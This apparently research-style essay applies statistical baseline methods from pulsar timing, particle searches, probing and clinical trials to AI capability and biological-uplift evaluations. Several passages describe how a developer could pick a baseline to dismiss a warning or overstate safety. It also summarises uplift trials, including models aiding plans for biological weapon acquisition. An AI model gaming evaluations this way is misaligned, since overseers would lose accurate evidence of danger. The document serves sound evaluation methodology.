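NANOGrav regards this pattern as the definitive test for a background. The 15-year data are 176 times as probable under a model with the pattern as under one in which all pulsars have the same slow noise but it is uncorrelated between them. When Dai and colleagues replaced the log-uniform prior, the ratio rose to between 263 and 300, even though the estimated background became weaker. The correlations fit a weaker background better, so the inflated estimate had hidden some of the evidence that the signal was real.

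The correlations are much weaker evidence about the size of the background. An estimate from them alone is 2.1, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.1. When Dai and colleagues scrambled the data to destroy the correlations, the standard estimate hardly changed, so it must come almost entirely from the power in individual pulsars. Hazboun and colleagues likewise found that including the correlations did not remove the bias in their simulations. A distinctive pattern can therefore establish that an effect exists even when the baseline distorts the estimate of its size.

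### What carries over to AI evaluation

Capability evaluators face the same choice between guarding against a false discovery and guarding against a false limit. Suppose an analyst lets each benchmark's trend bend independently, to avoid mistaking the quirks of a few benchmarks for faster AI progress. If progress speeds up slightly on all of them, the separate bends can absorb the shared change, just as separate red-noise terms absorbed the shared background. The analyst could defend this flexibility as caution when declining to announce an acceleration, but not when setting an upper limit on it, because the limit could fall below the true acceleration.

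Dai and colleagues recommend publishing the best fit without a prior next to the Bayesian estimate, and evaluators could easily do the same. If the two differed greatly, readers would know that much of the answer comes from the prior. Estimating the baseline's typical variation from many benchmarks or developers could also help, if enough are available.

A distinctive pattern would be harder to find in capability evaluations. If AI assistance is speeding up research, progress might accelerate most in teams that use AI heavily and in work that doesn't have to wait for computing power. A general change in the trend would not easily produce that combination. But no theory predicts the exact form of this pattern, whereas general relativity does predict one for pairs of pulsars, and evaluators who look for a loosely defined pattern can find one by chance.

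AI evaluators also have far less data. NANOGrav's 11-year dataset contains more than 300,000 arrival times from 45 pulsars, while Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models depends on 13 record-setting models. With so few points, a prior or a flexible trend can have even more influence. Pulsar astronomers could also expect longer observation to resolve the problem with Jupiter, because the planet's orbit repeats and gravitational waves do not follow that cycle. Evaluators can't count on more data helping in the same way, because benchmarks, models and training methods all change while the data accumulate.

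## Particle searches: testing a baseline for false signals and carrying the doubt forward

Particle physicists usually have plenty of data but often have no formula for the baseline. At the Large Hadron Collider, they measure the particles that come out of a collision and calculate the mass of a single parent particle that could have produced them. Known processes give a smooth spectrum of masses, and a new particle adds a narrow bump at its mass. The Higgs boson appeared partly as a small excess of photon pairs with a mass near 125 gigaelectronvolts.

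The background under such a bump can be much larger than the bump. Dauncey, Kenzie and colleagues (2014) point out in *Handling uncertainties in background shapes* that small changes in the background's shape can then greatly change the apparent signal. Suppose the mass range where the bump would lie contains 100 background events on average, with a random scatter of 10. The analyst subtracts an assumed background from the count and treats the remainder as signal.

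| Assumed background | Typical 95% upper limit if there is no signal | False discoveries at three standard deviations | Limits that fall below a real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 events (too low) | 26 events | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 100 events (correct) | 16 events | 0.13% | 5% |
| 110 events (too high) | 6 events | 0.003% | 26% |

If the assumed background is 10 events too high, subtracting it makes any real signal look 10 events smaller than it is, and the upper limit on the signal is 10 events too strict. If the assumed background is 10 events too low, 10 ordinary events remain after the subtraction and look like a signal.

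Physicists searching for a bump have data on both sides of it, so they can interpolate the baseline. An evaluator testing the newest AI model has to extrapolate, so uncertainty about the baseline formula raises the upper bound on the effect more. In the example of nine models with a noise of 2 points, joint fits to a 6-point jump at the last model gave typical upper bounds of 10.2 points with a straight line, 11.6 with a quadratic and 14.7 with a cubic. If the fifth model had been 6 points too high instead, the bound would have been 9.5 with the line and 9.8 with the cubic.

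### Fitting a signal to data without one

*Log Gaussian Cox Process Background Modeling in High Energy Physics* (Frid, Barak and colleagues, 2025) describes how ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson, tests a background formula. Physicists simulate data without a signal, then fit them with the formula plus a signal of adjustable size. Any signal they find is spurious, and they include its size in the final result as a systematic error, meaning one that more data of the same kind would not average out.

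An evaluator can do the same with the nine models. Suppose progress without a jump might follow the gentle curve 0.2t² instead of a straight line. Fitting a straight line and a jump to scores on that curve gives a false jump of 3 points, as in the earlier example of an incomplete baseline. The fit to the real scores gave a jump of 6 points with a standard error of 2.5. The evaluator adds the two errors in quadrature, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

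total error = √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.9 points

The estimated jump is still 6 points, but its significance falls from 2.4 standard deviations to 1.5, and the typical upper bound rises from 10.2 to 12.5. This is a simple example of *conservative propagation*, in which the analyst includes uncertainty about the baseline in the final error or bound and guards most against the more harmful mistake.

Adding in quadrature treats the 3 points as the typical size of an error that could go either way, which may be too optimistic. If the trend flattens, following −0.2t², the straight line always makes the jump look 3 points too small. The original bound then falls below the true jump in 32% of repetitions, and the widened bound still does so in 9%. Adding the full 3 points to the original bound would reduce the rate to the intended 5%.

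The test also needs enough simulated data, because chance fluctuations in a small simulation can look like a signal. According to Frid and colleagues, physicists generally need at least ten times as many simulated background events as they expect in the real data. Croft (2026), in *Gaussian Process Eigenmodes for Statistical and Systematic Uncertainties in Template Fits*, gives a formula for the loss of precision when simulation is the only source of information about the background. The signal's standard error rises by 5% with ten times as many simulated events as real ones, and by 41% with equal numbers.

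A large simulation can still have the wrong shape. Particle physicists can base theirs on well-tested theories, but the curve 0.2t² was a guess. Halving its curvature would halve the false jump to 1.5 points and leave the real jump at 2.0 standard deviations.

### Taking the envelope of several formulas

With discrete profiling, the analyst doesn't have to choose a single background formula. Dauncey and colleagues developed the method for CMS, the other experiment that discovered the Higgs boson. The analyst lists plausible formulas, fits each one at a range of signal sizes, and records the misfit, which is roughly the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its variance. The lowest misfit at each signal size forms a curve called the envelope. The 68% interval contains the signal sizes where the envelope is within 1 of its minimum, and the 95% interval contains those where it is within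 about 4.

Dauncey and colleagues tried this on simulated photon pairs with a planted signal of size 1.

| Background formula | Estimated signal | 68% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.93 | 0.43 to 1.40 |
| Exponential | 0.72 | 0.27 to 1.24 |
| Straight line | 0.01 | −0.46 to 0.52 |
| Envelope of all formulas | 0.93 | 0.37 to 1.40 |

The exponential fits almost as well as the power law, so it extends the interval downwards. The straight line fits so badly that it doesn't affect the interval, so the analyst needs no separate rule to exclude it. In repeated simulations, fitting one wrong formula could bias the estimate by up to half a standard error, while the envelope kept the bias to about a tenth.

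These formulas all have two parameters. To compare formulas with different numbers of parameters, the analyst adds a penalty, as in the Akaike criterion:

penalised misfit = misfit + c × number of background parameters

When Dauncey and colleagues added formulas with up to six parameters and no penalty (c = 0), the most flexible polynomial determined the entire envelope. With c = 1, the 95% interval was −0.18 to 2.11, slightly wider than the −0.18 to 1.92 from the two-parameter formulas alone. With c = 2, the more complex formulas had no effect. CMS chose c = 1. A larger penalty gives smaller statistical errors but more bias when the true background is complicated. Dauncey and colleagues considered it more conservative to let the known statistical error dominate.

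In their example, the result hardly depended on the penalty once c reached 1, but with nine AI models the penalty can matter a lot. Suppose the line, the quadratic and the cubic all put the jump at 6 points, and each extra term reduces the misfit by 1, the average reduction for a term that fits only noise. With c = 1, the penalty cancels that reduction, so all three baselines fit equally well at 6 points once the penalty is included. The cubic has the widest error, so it sets the upper bound, at 14.7 points. With c = 2, the penalty favors the simpler baselines, and the upper bound falls to 10.5 points.

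### Choosing terms one at a time

Many physicists instead use stepwise selection, adding terms to the background model until the fit stops improving much. Williams found this method to be biased. They stop based on how much the next term improves the overall fit, which is a poor guide to whether the omitted terms resemble the signal. If those terms do resemble it, the fit counts their part of the background as signal.

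The direction of this bias is hard to predict. When Williams increased the simulated data from a million background events to a billion, the bias changed sign, because the procedure stopped one term later on average.

Williams's remedy uses the symmetry of the bump. He keeps all the antisymmetric terms in every baseline, because including them reduces precision only slightly. He then considers all 64 combinations of the symmetric terms and takes an envelope with c = 2. Including the uncertainty about which combination is right made the intervals 10% to 20% longer, and the intervals contained the true signal about as often as they should.

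For strong signals, selecting terms raised the significance by only about 10% over the broad baseline, which included every term. An analyst who can tolerate the broad baseline's longer intervals can therefore use it throughout.

### Allowing for an error shaped like the signal

The safeguard method of Priel and colleagues concentrates on the baseline error that matters most, one with the same shape as the signal. They replace the assumed background with a mixture:

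new background = (1 − ε) × assumed background + ε × signal shape

Here ε is the share of the background that looks like signal. It can be negative if the assumed background is too high where the signal would lie. An analyst cannot distinguish this share from a real signal using only the data under test, so they also need calibration data known to contain no signal. Fitting both datasets together limits how large ε can be.

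Priel and colleagues tested the safeguard with 1,000 calibration events and searches containing about 100 background events. It restored the expected false discovery rate whether the assumed background was too high or too low, and reduced the chance of finding real signals by less than 10% in their examples. In another test, they fitted a slightly wrong formula to the calibration data. False discoveries at two standard deviations were then four times as common as they should have been, and the safeguard removed the excess.

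The spurious-signal test only widens the error, while the safeguard can also correct the estimate. Suppose a straight line fitted to earlier series of AI scores, known to contain no jumps, produces a false jump of 3 points, give or take 1. The evaluator can then lower the estimate for the ninth model from 6 points to 3, with an error of 2.7 and an upper bound of 7.5. If the false jumps in the earlier series average zero but leave an uncertainty of 3 points, the estimate stays at 6 and the upper bound is 12.5, as before. These corrections are valid only if the earlier series bend in much the same way as the one being tested.

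### Limits when part of the background is unknown

Some experiments have backgrounds that nobody can model or calibrate. Aalbers (2022), in *Deficit hawks*, gives the example of a long cylindrical detector in which the signal would be spread evenly but an unknown background is stronger near the edge. Physicists would normally choose an inner region before seeing the data and ignore everything outside it. They lose data if the region is too small and let in background if it is too large.

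A *deficit hawk* tests many regions and bases the upper limit on the one with the strongest shortfall of events relative to the signal being tested. Choosing the lowest result would normally make the limit too strict. To prevent this, the analyst simulates data with a signal and no unknown background, chooses among regions in the same way, and sets the threshold so that the limit is wrong no more often than intended. An unknown background only adds events, so it can only raise the limit. Aalbers estimates that the method could improve typical limits by a factor of two for experiments whose backgrounds are partly known.

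An evaluator could use the same idea with several benchmarks. Suppose the newest model's true jump is 6 points on each of five benchmarks, and the estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the evaluator took the lowest estimate and added the usual 1.645 standard errors, the resulting upper bound would be below the true jump 23% of the time. Adding 2.32 standard errors instead would reduce this to 5%.

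| Distortion of the scores | Typical bound from the average | Typical bound from the deficit hawk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Memorised answers add 10 points on four benchmarks | 15.8 points | 11.8 points |
| Poor prompting removes 10 points on one benchmark | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |

The deficit hawk does better than the average when memorisation inflates most scores. But poor prompting or refusals can lower a score, and the deficit hawk then selects the benchmark that most understates the model's ability, which gives a bound of 1.8 points, far below the true jump. The method is therefore suitable only if the evaluator can show that any unknown distortion raises scores.

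It also cannot establish a discovery where the unknown background might imitate the signal. Aalbers suggests basing any discovery claim on a core region known to be free of unknown background, and using the wider data only to set the upper limit. In his example, this nearly halves the upper limit compared with using the core alone.

### Smooth baselines without a formula

A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to smooth curves according to how much they vary and how quickly they bend, without requiring a formula. A log-Gaussian Cox process uses such a curve to model the logarithm of the event rate, and suits small counts better. Frid and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary formulas on simulated datasets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 events.

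In data without a signal, the Gaussian process generally found none. Near the middle of the range, the Cox process and the ordinary formulas found false signals of up to about 2% of the events. The Cox process did worse near the edges and where the background rose sharply.

The methods ranked differently when the researchers planted a signal. In the datasets with 100 events, the Gaussian process assigned most of the signal to the background. The Cox process worked well for signals up to about 5% of the background but badly underestimated larger ones, and more data made the underestimation worse. Ordinary formulas recovered the signals almost exactly.

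The comparison is not perfectly even, because the Gaussian process represented the signal as a flexible local variation, while the other methods used a bump of known shape. The Gaussian process's poor recovery may therefore be partly due to how Frid and colleagues modelled the signal. Even so, a good result on a spurious-signal test is clearly not enough to validate a baseline, because one that absorbs every bump also produces no false signals.

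### What "conservative" means when errors have different costs

The conservative choice of baseline depends on which mistake the analyst wants to avoid, as it does with red noise in pulsar timing. Priel and colleagues allow only positive values of ε in the version of their safeguard that protects against false discoveries, and only negative values in the version that protects against false exclusions.

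AI evaluators may use the same result both to support a safety claim and to issue a warning. Suppose a jump of 11 points or more would require stronger safeguards, and the developer considers two rules for when to act on the result for the nine models.

| Rule | Straight line alone (error 2.5) | With the 3-point spurious signal (error 3.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the 95% upper bound is below 11 points | Bound of 10.2, so no action | Bound of 12.5, so action |
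| Act only if the jump is at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero | 2.4, so action | 1.5, so no action |

The extra doubt reverses both decisions. Under the upper-bound rule, it stops the developer from claiming safety on weak evidence. Under the significance rule, it lets the developer dismiss a warning, although the estimated jump is still 6 points. A developer who wanted to do so would have a reason to look for a more strongly curved baseline and could describe the choice as caution.

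The better rule depends on how bad each error is. If missing a danger is K times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense when the probability of danger is above 1/(K + 1). Acting at a probability of 5% is reasonable if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for 95% is reasonable only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. The comparison shows how much the two rules differ in the certainty they require, although a confidence level is not a probability of danger.

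The upper-bound rule produces more false alarms when the baseline is very uncertain. If there were no jump, the bound would still reach 11 points, and so trigger action, in 34% of repetitions with a cubic baseline, compared with 0.4% with a straight line. This may be acceptable if the action is a few weeks of further testing, but less so if it is a long delay to a useful product. In either case, the evaluator should report the 6-point estimate with its full error of 3.9.

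### When the envelope excludes nothing

Anyone can make an envelope's upper bound as loose as they like by adding more and more flexible baselines. For the nine models, a fourth-degree polynomial gives a typical bound of 22 points and a fifth-degree one gives 40. A seventh-degree polynomial, the most flexible that the first eight models can determine, gives about 380. Critics can fairly object that such a bound excludes nothing, and that an evaluator who insists on it can never rule out a dangerous jump or confirm a real one.

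With c = 1, the penalty on average only cancels the improvement from each unnecessary term, so it does not solve this problem. With c = 2, the typical bound stays at 10.5 even if the envelope includes the seventh-degree polynomial. But the larger penalty relies on the true trend being simple. In the simulations by Dauncey and colleagues, some of the clearest biases appeared when the true background was a polynomial with five or six parameters, and c = 2 made them worse.

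The better reply to the objection is to justify the family of baselines with evidence other than the score under test. Williams chooses the most complex term based on how narrow a bump the background could plausibly produce. Polynomials up to the tenth order can imitate a background bump about three times as wide as the signal, so if the baseline includes them, only narrower bumps count as evidence of a new particle.

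An evaluator can reject the seventh-degree polynomial without looking at the ninth score. Fitted to the first eight scores, it predicts the ninth with a standard error of 227 points, and nobody who has followed AI progress expects scores to swing that much between releases. The cubic is harder to reject. If earlier series on the same scale have bent as sharply as a cubic allows, the evidence supports a bound of 14.7 points.

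The evaluator also has to use the same family of baselines to set an upper limit on the jump and to judge whether it differs from zero. Otherwise, a developer could use a straight line to claim that the jump is below 11 points, then use a cubic to claim that it is only 1.1 standard deviations above zero and therefore no cause for concern. Each claim is correct for its own baseline, but a developer who accepts the cubic as plausible has to give up the 11-point limit.

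## Control tasks and planted effects

When physicists fit a signal to simulated data that contains none, they are using what other fields call a *negative control*. This is a task or group in which no effect should appear, so any effect found there is false. A *positive control* is a task or group in which an effect is known to exist, sometimes because it was planted there, and it shows whether the method can find that effect.

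### Training a classifier on random labels

Researchers often use a *probe* to study what a language model has learned. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the model's internal states. High accuracy suggests that the model represents grammar, but a flexible probe could also achieve it by identifying each word and memorising its usual label.

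Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a negative control for this, which they call a *control task*. They gave every distinct word a random label from the 45 parts of speech in their data and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

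| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real labels. Results on the random labels show that the large network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It did not help; the large network's selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

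The control task also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which would raise its accuracy there even if that layer represented grammar no better.

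Selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from grammar. High accuracy on random labels shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. In a harder task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A network scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7 points. It still beat a simpler probe by 3.3 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a network may be the better choice there, because the simpler probe cannot extract some of the information.

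*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memory is part of knowing a language. The paper recommends using the most accurate probe available.

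The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe.

The choice of control may matter less in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with the critics' control, which alters the model's states instead of the labels. The two gave largely similar results in tests on English, French and Spanish, and the paper recommends using either rather than relying on accuracy alone. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

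### A laboratory task that novices could do without AI

Random labels can expose a method that finds effects that aren't there, but uplift studies can also miss a real effect if the task leaves little room for AI to help. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees without laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

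Participants had to insert a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to produce the protein, and prepare a sample for mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

| Outcome | Internet only (of 5) | Internet and o1 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
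| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their protocol had low resolving power because people without AI could mostly complete it. They define a high-resolution protocol as one that few or no people in the control group can finish. With five people per group, a one-sided Fisher's test can reach the 5% level only if at most one person in the control group succeeds. Three people in the control group succeeded within two attempts, so even if all five people with AI had succeeded, the p-value would have been 0.22. More participants would have improved the test, but if 60% of people succeed without AI, AI cannot raise the success rate by more than a factor of 1.67.

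Expert help probably raised the baseline too. In both groups, biologists assisted participants who were stuck and gave those who could not continue brief guidance before a second attempt. Four people in the internet group needed a second attempt, compared with two in the AI group. If this means the experts helped the internet group more, their help would have hidden part of any gain from AI. The researchers warn against taking the control group's success rate at face value for this reason.

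Their definition of resolution accounts only for tasks that are too easy. The trial by Hong and colleagues counts as high resolution because very few people completed the core tasks without AI, but hardly anyone completed them with AI either. If almost nobody can finish a task even with good help, we can't tell from the results that the help was good.

Finding a protocol that is both realistic and high-resolution would require testing many candidates on volunteers. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing a realistic protocol and making it harder, for instance with a time limit, missing reagents or mislabelled samples. They also recommend dividing it into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous segment. On the first attempt in the pilot, nine of the ten participants passed day one and everyone who reached day three passed it, so nearly all the difference between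 the groups arose on day two.

The researchers argue that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would record the number and type of mistakes in each segment and observe how people use the AI. While designing the study, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but its long answers slowed people down. Based on these observations, they proposed a possible safeguard in which models would refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

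With ten participants, description was clearly the better use of the data, but it is less convincing as a general rule. The researchers argue that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies, but a developer that has set a danger threshold has to decide whether a model has crossed it. Observing mistakes cannot give an upper bound on the gain. A larger study can provide both a description and a bound, as Hong and colleagues did by examining chat logs alongside success rates.

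A descriptive study also needs enough people to observe rare events. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people with AI to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

### When "no difference" counts as evidence

Drug researchers call a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one *assay sensitivity*. An international guideline, published in the United States as the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), explains why this matters. If a drug does better than a placebo, the result itself shows that the trial could detect a difference, but if it does no better, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it did.

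Erick Turner and Martin Tramèr write in *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* that treatments considered effective often fail to beat placebo because the trial lacked assay sensitivity. The FDA guideline lists depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies as examples of conditions where this happens.

Researchers have nevertheless treated a test's failure to find a difference as evidence that treatments are the same. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the claim was based only on a test that failed to find a difference. A quarter of the reports had 20 or fewer patients per group.

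The guideline's advice on side effects is especially relevant to dangerous capabilities. To show that a drug does not cause a certain harm, a trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. Otherwise nobody knows whether the trial would have detected the harm. A developer that reports no dangerous uplift is making the same kind of claim.

According to the guideline, researchers who hope to find no difference in a trial also have less reason to prevent problems that would hide one, such as patients who don't take the drug or who would have recovered anyway. In an uplift study, the equivalents are participants who ignore the AI and participants who could do the task without it.

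Comparing a new model with an older one can still hide the effect being measured. In migraine research, *A victim of its own progress* warns that if an established drug fails to work in a trial, even an inert treatment can appear just as good. Similarly, if participants hardly use either AI model, a much stronger new model will seem no more dangerous than the older one.

If similar trials have regularly detected effective treatments, drug researchers can sometimes use that record as evidence that a new trial could have detected an effect. Few uplift trials exist, and their tasks, participants and models vary widely, so a null result needs such evidence from within the same study.

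### Positive controls for capability studies

The FDA recommends a trial with three groups, where one receives the new drug, one a placebo and one a drug known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial had assay sensitivity, meaning it could detect an effective drug. An uplift study could similarly give a third group access to a human expert.

Suppose Hong and colleagues had added a group of 76 people with expert help, and 20 of them had completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group. That would have shown that the trial could detect a fourfold gain, and the four successes with AI would be good evidence that the models helped far less than an expert. If only six people had succeeded with expert help, we could conclude little from the lack of a gain from AI, since the tasks might have been too hard for any help to make a difference in the time available.

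A positive control should have an effect close to the smallest one that matters. A trial that detects a fourfold gain from unlimited expert help might still miss a twofold gain from AI. To get a smaller effect, the evaluator could limit the expert to a few questions a week, or use several groups with different amounts of help. A harder protocol with mislabelled samples could also serve as a positive control if pilot work has shown that AI reliably helps people notice the problem, but the gain on that task would not represent the average gain.

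Evaluators can also include a group that uses a model known to be stronger than the one under study. This is useful for testing smaller or older models, but there may be no model stronger than the newest frontier model. Evaluators also have to know that the stronger model helps people more, which higher benchmark scores do not guarantee.

The easiest positive control is a gain that the analyst adds to the scores. In the nine-model example, the analyst can add 6 points to the newest model's real score, repeat the two-stage fit and see how much of the added gain the baseline absorbs. In a least-squares fit with a fixed formula, this amount is the same whether or not the real scores already contain a jump. If the analysis uses a prior or chooses the baseline from the data, the share absorbed can depend on the size of the added gain, so the analyst should try several sizes.

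Pulsar astronomers planted effects and found that their limits were too strict, and Ho and colleagues planted a doubling in simulated AI progress. But adding an effect to finished data tests only the analysis. It cannot show whether participants ignored the AI or whether the task was too hard, so a trial with people still needs a positive-control group.

Guidelines for AI trials do not yet require a group in which an effect is known to exist. None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends one, though the paper advises researchers to check in a pilot whether tasks are too easy or too hard, and to consider equivalence tests when they expect little or no effect. In research on language models' internal states, some researchers check that their method can find a known effect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret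 Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) first reproduced another team's results on detecting deception, to confirm that its probes worked.

An Anthropic trial listed by Vaccaro and colleagues comes close to the design that uses a stronger model. People drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without AI, a significant gain. The ratios for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were 1.7 and 1.5, and neither gain was significant. The Opus result shows that the trial could detect a 2.5-fold gain, but not that it could reliably detect a 1.7-fold one. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported a significant 2.1-fold gain on the same kind of task, which is another reason not to read that model's later nonsignificant result as an absence of uplift.

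### Subtracting the gain on control tasks

Evaluators could also use control tasks to adjust a capability estimate, in much the same way as selectivity adjusts a probe's accuracy:

adjusted gain = gain on target tasks − gain on control tasks

Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor on the target tasks, which test dangerous biology, and 9 points higher on control tasks from an unrelated field. Subtracting the control gain from the target gain leaves 6 points. This correction makes sense if the 9 points came from something like better prompting or more lenient marking, which would have raised both scores even if the model had not changed.

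General AI progress also raises scores on control tasks, because a model that reasons better will usually do better in both fields. Vaccaro and colleagues cite analyses in which even scores on safety benchmarks often rose with general capability. If the evaluator wants to know how much more the new model can do in dangerous biology, general progress is part of the effect, and subtracting the gain on control tasks removes it. The same pair of gains, one in each field, is compatible with very different effects.

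| Source of the 9-point gain on control tasks | Effect on the target tasks | Share removed by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompting adds 9 points to both sets of tasks | 6 points | None |
| Better prompting adds 5 points to both, and real progress adds 4 to the control tasks | 10 points | 40% |
| Real progress adds all 9 points | 15 points | 60% |

An upper bound based on the subtraction could also be wrong. If each gain has an independent standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 10.7 points. In the third case, the true effect is 15 points, which is above that bound.

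For 6 points to be the right answer, everything that raised the control scores must be separate from the effect being measured, and it must have raised the target scores by the same 9 points. Whether the first condition holds depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is whether the developer trained the model specifically in dangerous biology, it is reasonable to subtract general progress as part of the baseline.

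The second condition can fail when the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the control score rose from 80% to 89% and the target score from 50% to 65%. Under the response curve behind Anthropic's index, if both tests have equal steepness, the same increase in ability would raise the target score by 17 points. The observed gain of 15 points is slightly smaller, so the apparent 6-point gain specific to biology is an artefact. If the control score instead rose from 50% to 59% and the target score from 80% to 95%, general progress would explain only 5 points of the target gain, leaving about 10.

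Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing control tasks that have similar starting scores to the target tasks and have responded similarly to past improvements. They should also publish the gains on both sets of tasks alongside the difference between them.

In a randomised uplift trial, a control task is more useful for detecting differences between the groups than for correcting the uplift estimate. If the AI group also does better on a manual task for which nobody may use AI, its members may be more skilled or more motivated. They may also have learned something from the AI that carried over, in which case subtracting their lead would remove part of the benefit. Testing both groups before the AI group gets access would help distinguish these explanations.
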